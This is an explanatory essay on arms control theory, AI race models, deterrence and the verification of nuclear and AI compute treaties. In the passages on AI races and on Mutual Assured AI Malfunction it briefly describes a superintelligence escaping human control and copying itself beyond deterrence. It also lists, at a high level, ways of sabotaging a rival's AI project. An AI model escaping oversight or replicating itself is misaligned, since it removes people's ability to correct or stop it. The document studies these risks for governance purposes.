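Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms. A government that wants to prove its good behaviour can let inspectors in. With enough access, they would catch any violation quickly, and neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation must therefore account for why governments refuse that access.

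Coe and Vaynman's explanation is what they call the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who look for banned weapons also see other things. A visit to a military base may confirm that it holds no banned missiles, but it also helps the visitors work out how to attack the base.

The model has two states, one that might arm and one that wants to prevent this. In each round, the second state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to start arming in secret. Arming costs money and may not succeed in any given round. If it succeeds, the balance of power shifts and the second state has to offer better terms. Until arming succeeds, the second state may notice the attempt, and inspectors make this more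 likely.

In a deal, the second state offers good terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal saves, G is what the new weapons would gain and k is the cost of trying to build them. Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success each round, a detection rate of about 11 per cent is enough to deter it. If the chance is 20 per cent, the rate has to be about 38 per cent. The faster a state could build a weapon, the more closely others have to watch it. A ban on nuclear weapons also needs closer watching than a limit of 100, because a few hidden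 bombs matter more when nobody else has any.

Sometimes spies and satellites can detect enough to deter cheating, so the two sides can agree without inspections. Otherwise, they need inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

A simpler example shows how this can rule out an agreement. Suppose an arms race would leave each side 10 units worse off, and inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose secrets worth 6 units to the inspected state. That state still gains 4 by agreeing. If the secrets were worth 12, it would lose 2 and should refuse, even though both sides want to avoid the race. Lighter inspections might expose secrets worth only 3, but they won't reassure the other side if they miss too much cheating.

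Exposed secrets harm the inspected state only because the inspecting state might use them. If the inspecting state could bind itself never to use them, the inspected state could safely grant any amount of access. In the model, the two sides would then always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

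Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials concluded that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff might learn how to get past his guards. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. No amount of access would have both satisfied American officials and kept Saddam safe, and the United States invaded in 2003.

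Between the wars, the main naval powers limited their battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could easily spot them. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so these limits would have needed inspectors. Inspection had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept it at home. The head of its navy ministry feared that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard". British stocks were so low that France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

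In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. It later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. For the second round, American officials designed narrower inspections, with access to only one production site. A sensor there would detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

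Iraq is the best of these tests because the evidence of Saddam's fears comes from private conversations. The INF Treaty is less convincing because Soviet leaders became more relaxed about inspections just as Gorbachev was changing much else in Soviet policy. Better inspections may have made the agreement possible, or a government that already wanted one may have decided it could tolerate inspections. Coe and Vaynman add that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share shows how important the rivalries were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off explains.

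The theory also fits the failure of the Baruch Plan, since inspectors in the Soviet Union would have found targets for American bombers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, which is harder after what the CIA did in Iraq. Another option is to put the dangerous activity under international ownership, as Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants proposed for uranium. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that an international monopoly on AI would need less invasive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty.

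### Technologies with civil and military uses

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They asked how easily an observer could tell military uses from civil ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy used each technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

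| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civil uses look different | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checking | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military and civil uses look alike | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

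Nuclear technology shows why both features matter. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders can't judge its purpose without inspecting it. But inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from visiting a nuclear plant, so governments can usually accept the risk of admitting them.

Satellites became harder to limit by treaty as they became more useful. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials thought their own intelligence could detect a violation. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and armed forces increasingly depended on satellites. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and it had no good way to prove that the shuttle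 was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Scholars can apply the theory to the same case in different ways. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on a similar one in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which by then sat in underground silos while space rockets still took off from open launch pads. Both changed in the same years, so comparing these two negotiations can't show which mattered more.

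Vaynman and Volpe put AI among the technologies with the worst prospects for agreed limits. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a government that let a rival examine the code would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that governments limit how they use AI rather than what they possess. This might work for some military uses, but a government would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. Vaynman and Volpe think such late detection may be tolerable, but it would not be for a superintelligence that escaped control, because people might have no chance to respond.

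Their forecast also goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much military AI is of this kind. More importantly, a treaty against superintelligence would forbid both civil and military projects, so inspectors would have to distinguish training a very powerful system from ordinary use of similar chips, rather than civil projects from military ones. That may be easier or harder, depending on what methods are available for monitoring chips.

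### Political change and uncertainty

The physical features of a weapon change slowly, but rivals sometimes reach an agreement after years of failure. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), explains this through domestic politics. She argues that arms control agreements become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled government or public unrest makes other countries less sure what to expect. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

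Vaynman argues that a formal agreement is worth trying when governments are unsure whether their rivals will cheat. This is surprising because people usually blame uncertainty for conflict. But if governments are confident that a rival will cheat, no deal is worth the risk, and if they are confident that it won't, they can rely on an informal understanding.

In the invented example below, a state gains 10 from an informal understanding if its rival keeps to it and loses 20 if the rival cheats. It gains 8 or loses 8 under an agreement with light monitoring, and gains 4 or loses 2 under one with strict inspections. The table gives the state's average result for each belief about how likely the rival is to cheat.

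| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Strict inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −8.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 | Strict inspections |
| 90% | −17.0 | −6.4 | −1.4 | No deal |

When states become less sure of each other, friendly ones move from the first row to the second, which Vaynman calls hedging, and hostile ones move from the last row to the third, which she calls risking. The hostile states still think their rival will probably cheat, but strict inspections make an agreement worth the risk.

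Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Soviet advisers had noted that Reagan was in political trouble at home. Vaynman infers that they wondered whether the United States had become more serious about restraint, though she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

In the dissertation on which the book is based, Vaynman (2014) also examined agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She found that leadership changes and unrest both made an agreement more likely, after accounting for other influences. But governments change often and rarely sign such agreements, so a new leader improves the odds but usually doesn't bring an agreement. For AI, this suggests that officials should have a draft treaty and an inspection plan ready, since they can't predict when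 a rival's politics will shift. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and the next opportunity for an agreement might come too late if AI advances quickly.

### How an AI race differs from an arms race

In most arms races, each side fears the other's weapons. A state that builds advanced AI also has reason to fear its own, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone. Nuclear war would also have devastated both superpowers, but building another warhead did not in itself risk destroying the country that built it.

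Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that each divide their effort between speed and safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the less effort it has put into safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states. The outcome depends on how reliably a small lead wins the race and how much a state minds if its rival wins without a disaster.

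Suppose both states are equally capable and fully careful, and one considers accepting a 10 per cent risk of disaster to go faster. If luck largely decides the race, going faster might raise its chance of winning, under the model's formula, from 50 per cent to only about 52, which isn't worth the risk. If a small lead is nearly decisive, its chance might rise to 88 per cent. A state that considers defeat as bad as disaster would then take the risk, but one that would lose only a little from a rival's safe victory would stay careful in either kind of race.

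It therefore matters whether the winner's lead would last. The American monopoly on the bomb ended after four years, and other countries survived it. If a lead in AI fades as quickly, the loser suffers a setback and can be patient. But if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently, its rivals might accept a high risk of disaster to prevent this.

Information about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states that discover a large gap between them tend to relax, while two that discover they are close tend to neglect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. An agreement that let inspectors measure each side's progress could therefore make such a decisive race more dangerous,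 unless it also limited that progress.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard catching up can increase or reduce the danger of a race, depending on the laggard. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, so catching up increases the danger. A very hostile laggard that is only slightly behind has a reason to gamble on an unsafe system, so catching up reduces the danger. Hatz's review credited the paper with the simpler finding that close races are especially dangerous. The full result complicates the case for controls on chip exports, because keeping a hostile rival far behind may be safer than letting it catch up, but keeping it slightly behind may be the most dangerous outcome.

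*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. Players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. But the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and the players risked only losses to themselves, not a disaster for everyone.

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, safety research can also backfire. Suppose a state will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent for a more powerful system. If that system carries a 20 per cent risk, the state settles for a weaker one with a 2 per cent risk. If researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful system to 8 per cent, the state deploys it, and the risk rises from 2 to 8 per cent. Further research would eventually bring the risk below 2 per cent.

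This does not make a race inevitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states would choose to pause if they thought losing control of AI was much worse than losing the race. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

A simplified version of the argument uses the same figure. The winning state gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each racer has an independent 15 per cent chance of losing control, so if both race, the chance that at least one loses control is about 28 per cent. The table gives each state's average result for different levels of harm from a disaster.

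| Cost of a disaster to each state | Rival pauses: race or pause | Rival races: race or pause | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +4.0 or 0 | −8.3 or −13.0 | Both race |
| 60 | −0.5 or 0 | −16.7 or −17.5 | Both race or both pause |
| 100 | −6.5 or 0 | −27.8 or −23.5 | Both pause |

When a disaster costs 30, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If it costs 60, each state prefers to pause only if the other will, so a treaty with good inspections could lead both to pause. If it costs 100, each state would pause even if the other did not. States are also more willing to pause when the winner's lead would fade, because winning is then worth less. If winning were worth only 3 instead of 10, both states would pause when a disaster cost 30.

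Whether rivals accept limits depends on how likely and how damaging their leaders believe a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that the perceived danger is growing, but these are weak evidence of what leaders believe. Leaders may also accept high risks when the alternative is defeat. The paper's model also includes a less hopeful case, in which the leading state pauses and a rival uses the pause to overtake it.

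Rivals need inspections even when they share a danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms, each of which would stop at a high level of risk if and only if its rivals stopped. When the firms can't observe each other well, each one carries on in the hope that the others will give up first.

### Deterrence as an explanation of nuclear peace

If fear of retaliation prevented nuclear war, treaties may deserve little credit for it. A threat can deter even if nobody is sure that the victim would carry it out. If a surprise attack would bring the attacker 10 units of benefit and nuclear retaliation would do it 1,000 units of harm, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation cancels the gain. But some of the victim's weapons have to survive the attack, as those on submarines probably would. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, they had reached what strategists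 call mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

The superpowers never fought a major war against each other, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba, and deterrence is an obvious explanation. But deterrence did not prevent every attack on a nuclear-armed state. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence reply that these wars stayed limited.

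The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would probably have prevented a third world war even if nuclear weapons had not existed. His view is hard to refute, because nobody can observe a Cold War without the bomb. Deterrence also does not explain well why false alarms did not lead to nuclear war. A threat influences people who are deciding whether to attack, but it may push them towards firing if they wrongly believe they are already under attack.

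Treaties and deterrence partly overlap as explanations for why the peace held. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences, which helped keep each side's threat of retaliation believable. Fear of retaliation also gave both governments a reason to negotiate. People who credit deterrence with keeping the peace can therefore still value the agreements that made deterrence more stable.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

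In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a great power would have to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other great powers would therefore sabotage a project to build a superintelligence before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not try to build one.

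A state could start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that did not work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten something else the rival valued. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are already exposed to such attacks by default, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide.

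They add that governments would have to keep the standoff stable. Each side would need to understand which actions would provoke which responses. Governments should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They should let rivals check which data centres only run consumer services. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the ABM Treaty.

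The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates afterwards. A state that relied on MAIM would have to act before a rival finished its project, on uncertain evidence of how close the rival was. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. But they also list setting thresholds among the problems with no neat solution. If a breakthrough came from better algorithms rather than a larger data centre, spies might not recognise it in time.

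Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined government, as Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor failed to stop Iraq. A country that lost a data centre could keep copies of its model weights elsewhere and start again, perhaps underground. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. This is a good argument about delay but a less persuasive one about cost, since a government that expected to dominate the world might consider the money well spent.

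An attack on a nuclear-armed country could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this by relying on cyberattacks, which can look like ordinary technical faults. But a hidden attack is a poor warning, because a government that blames its own engineers will not be deterred from trying again. An open attack is a clearer warning but is more likely to start a war, so a rival may doubt that anyone would risk one.

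Nuclear history gives some reason for that doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's support for attacking the Soviet Union, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme, as signs of how far states might go to stop a rival. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons.

Deterrence is even less useful once a misaligned AI is running beyond human control. Nuclear threats work on governments because governments have cities, armies and leaders to lose. An AI that could copy itself to other computers would have no cities to lose, and its aims might give it no reason to care about anything people could threaten. MAIM is meant to deter governments from building such a system. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that if one powerful system escapes, people may be unable to regain control. The threat therefore has to work every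 time, even on leaders who are sure that their own system is safe.

MAIM also depends on inspections, which rivals find hard to accept. Governments would have to leave some of their most valuable data centres open to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence let them hide their submarines. A government that admitted inspectors to prove that a data centre was harmless would also show a rival how to disable it. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, it would accept inspections only if it feared an uncontrolled race, or an attack based on a misunderstanding, more than exposing the data centre.

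## What inspectors can check in uranium, missiles and AI chips

Inspectors would see and miss different things at a plutonium store, a missile base and a data centre. Before a government admits a rival's inspectors, it needs to know what they would see, and the rival needs to know what they would miss. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an early study comparing nuclear and AI verification, reviewed how inspection had worked under three types of nuclear agreement. It concluded that, with preparation, limits on AI need be no harder to check than the nuclear limits that governments had already managed to check.

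The preparation Baker had in mind would require engineers to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments to set up a partial inspection system that they could extend quickly once they wanted a treaty. Baker's conclusion concerns AI systems that take thousands of specialised chips to train, so whether it continues to hold depends on how long dangerous systems will need that many.

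### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a bank's cash. A plant's operator declares how much material the plant held at the start of a period, how much it received and how much it shipped, and inspectors measure what remains. If a plant began with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 300 and shipped 350, it should hold 450. If inspectors find 444, six kilograms are missing. Cameras and tamper-evident seals monitor the stores between visits, so inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit.

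The agency compares such gaps with what it calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These figures are working standards, and a smaller amount could be enough for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and some specialists think a skilled designer could manage with much less. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium, three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The last two deadlines are longer because a country would need more time to turn those materials into a weapon.

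The method is weakest at large plants. If a factory extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and sensors in the pipework.

Chemical analysis can sometimes reveal what a country left out of its accounts. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples contained plutonium of different ages, which pointed to several rounds of extraction.

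### Counting missiles

Missiles are easier to count than grams of plutonium, but governments guard missile sites more closely. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, a paper from the British research institute BISI, explains that the INF Treaty and New START relied on strategic weapons being visible and tied to physical sites. Inspectors had to count the warheads under a missile's nose cone because satellites could not.

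Under New START, inspectors at a base could choose a missile for the host crew to open. The crew first put covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the crew said one of them was not a warhead, inspectors could test it with a neutron detector. Each missile and bomber also had its own identifying number, which inspectors could check against lists the two governments had exchanged. Inspectors learned the number that the treaty limited and very little else. The two sides carried out 328 inspections this way before the visits stopped in 2020.

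Each side could tolerate small errors in the count because both had hundreds of missiles, and one extra would not have changed the balance. But BISI warns that counting missiles is getting harder, because an observer often can't tell what a hypersonic glide vehicle is carrying, and software that helps commanders make decisions can't be seen from a satellite.

### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors also need a reason to visit one place rather than another. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had already hinted that two to four would be enough, but the Americans denied any such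 hint.

To see how much the difference between three and seven visits mattered, suppose a country hides ten tests among 100 unexplained tremors and a visit always reveals a test. Three visits to tremors chosen at random would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 53 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the number of unexplained tremors to 50, three visits would have a 50 per cent chance, almost as good as seven before. Better seismology could therefore make up for some of the missing visits, but each government would still have to decide what chance of catching a cheat was good enough.

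Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to make this point. Scientists had found that a test in a very large underground cavity would produce a much weaker tremor, but nobody knew how easily a country could dig such a cavity and keep it secret. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, supporters assumed it would be hard, and both presented their assumptions as science. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban and left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

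### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq deceived the IAEA in the 1980s without falsifying most of its accounts. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and nearly all the material Iraq had declared there was present. The bomb programme used other buildings and equipment. Inspectors had few practical ways to visit places a government had not declared, even on the same site.

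After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Western governments had been looking mainly for more modern technology. That June, inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads.

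The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, as CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) mentions. IAEA members approved a model text in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare related activities, such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, even where there is no nuclear material to measure. Inspectors can demand access to a location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of enriched uranium. About 140 countries have accepted these rules, but acceptance is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying them in 2021.

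### What inspectors could count in AI

Advanced AI chips pass through a narrower supply chain than uranium does. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) describe this chain in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, but doubt that it will stay so narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and one American company, Nvidia, dominates the design. A registry could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it from buyer to buyer.

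Training a large AI model takes many chips working together. Nvidia's H100, a common chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 chips could finish in 90 days, and with their cooling they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as roughly 37,000 American homes. Newer chips would need less space and power, but a run of this size would still take a large building, a big electricity supply and a network connecting thousands of processors. Satellite images and power companies' records could help locate the site.

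| | Nuclear material | Long-range missiles | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms | Launchers and warheads | Chips and operations |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium | Dozens of missiles | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Visible from outside | Reactors and large plants | Silos, submarines, bombers | Data centres and power lines |
| Likely way to cheat | Secret plants | Mobile or stored weapons | Smuggled chips; runs split between sites |
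| After a successful theft | The thief has one stock of material | Not a realistic danger | The thief can make unlimited copies |

The algorithms that make training efficient are ideas, which researchers can publish or carry from one company to another. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, fit on a single portable drive. CyberScoop quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that a single leaker was enough. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

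An agreement that depends on compute therefore has to work before training ends. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to give warning. The IAEA has a similar problem with plutonium, so it sets deadlines for detection.

Developers can also divide a training run among several buildings, perhaps in several countries. CyberScoop reported that researchers at the company Together trained the language model GPT-JT in 2022 on a mixture of chips connected by slow internet links. Inspectors would have to add up the work done at each site and decide who was responsible for the total.

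### How inspectors might check a training run

If a country declares its data centres, inspectors can check them by sampling. Suppose a company says all its 100,000 chips are answering customers' questions, but 5,000 of them are training a new model. If each chip keeps a log that the company can't alter, inspectors who read 60 randomly chosen logs have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5,000.

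The log has to record more than whether the chip was busy. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run and later show how the training had produced those snapshots. Inspectors could repeat short stretches of the run to check whether the declared data and methods led from one snapshot to the next. If they did this on a computer that both sides trusted, they might learn nothing beyond whether the declaration was true.

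*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners for a pause and independent researchers, proposes building some of the limits into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence, or connect only to a small fixed group of other chips, which would make large runs impractical. Most of these ideas come from earlier work by researchers at MIRI. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of them are ready, especially those that need new hardware. The many existing chips have no such limits.

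Every method that samples declared chips has the same weakness as the inspections at Tuwaitha. If the company kept the 5,000 chips in a secret building, they would not appear in the sample. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Shavit's proposal therefore includes monitoring the supply of chips, but anyone starting a registry now would have to find the chips already sold. The IAEA obtained the right to visit undeclared sites, under the Additional Protocol, only after it had been deceived. An AI treaty would need a similar provision from the beginning.

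### Competing treaty designs

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, both suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. But an agency can only check compliance with existing rules, and researchers disagree about what the rules should be.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement like the NPT in which only countries with strong enough AI regulation could have powerful chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation. Access to chips would be the reward for joining, as civil nuclear technology is under the NPT.

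MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Even 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days, though they would need five years to reach the threshold for a ban. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

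Al Ramiah and colleagues mention an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for a run and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for a group of chips. At 40 per cent efficiency, a group with that capacity would pass the ceiling in about three days, and a group a tenth of the size would pass it in about a month. So a regulator that watched only the largest groups would miss many ways to break the limit.

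Daley examines what it would take to verify a more modest agreement. The United States and China would declare all training runs above a threshold in advance and let monitors follow them. This would protect both countries against surprise without requiring either to limit its runs.

| Design | What it restricts | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Countries' access to advanced chips | National AI regulation and chip imports | Countries that can make their own chips |
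| MIRI draft | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations; some research | Registered chips and their use | Secret research |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training runs above a ceiling that experts revise | Chip registry; limits built into hardware | Hardware that is not yet ready |
| Daley's test case | Undeclared runs above a threshold | Chip logs and data centres | A leader that prefers surprise |

Belfield's regime would slow the spread of advanced AI, but it would not by itself stop the leading countries from building a system they could not control. If misalignment is the main danger, a disaster is most likely to happen at a leading laboratory in a country that is allowed to have its chips. The MIRI draft addresses that danger directly, but it would require the United States and China to give up what they are competing for. MIRI's own researchers say that governments do not yet have the political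 will for it.

The incentives for everyone else are also uncertain. Carl Robichaud, who runs a nuclear weapons programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most countries support the IAEA because it helps them with things like radiotherapy and power plants. He saw no obvious equivalent for AI, because companies already sell their models almost everywhere. Chips may be a better reward than models because they are expensive and in short supply, but only for countries that can't make or smuggle them.

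### A threshold that keeps falling

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it was in 1970, apart from some improvement in bomb design. A fixed limit on training compute, however, allows more capable models as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts results from many tests on a single scale, estimates that each year developers need about one-sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance.

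At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a sixth as many in a year and a thirty-sixth as many in two years. The table uses the same chips as the earlier example, running for 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 1.3 megawatts |
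| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

Within three years, a project that had needed the electricity of a small city would fit in a server room. MIRI's draft restricts research for the same reason. If algorithms kept improving at this rate and the draft's cap stayed at 10²⁴ operations, a run within the cap could achieve after three years what now takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The draft would have to stop the improvement or keep lowering the cap, and inspectors can't detect research on algorithms by counting equipment. To enforce its restrictions on research, the draft relies on legal bans, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which is a much weaker form of verification than counting chips.

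The rate is uncertain. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a requirement of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years, which would still be a large industrial project. Some improvements work only in very large runs, so a small developer may not benefit from all of them. But every published estimate shows the compute requirement falling, and AI systems now do some of the research that produces the improvements.

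Recent figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that the problem already exists. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this was very bad news for treaties that rely on compute. One such proposal had assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms, because governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them. A reply pointed out that "most" models need not include the largest, so the most capable ones may have used more.

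The reply is correct, but only partly reassuring. Whoever has the most compute will probably still build the most capable system, so monitoring the largest data centres remains a good way to find out who is ahead. It works poorly for keeping everyone below a fixed level of danger, because reaching that level takes less and less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one with less compute. This could work for a few years, but eventually the threshold would cover ordinary university and business computing, and inspectors would have far too many places to visit.

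A trained model can also improve without another training run. Daley notes that reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute on each question, and a treaty that counts only training compute would not cover this.

### Measuring capability instead of compute

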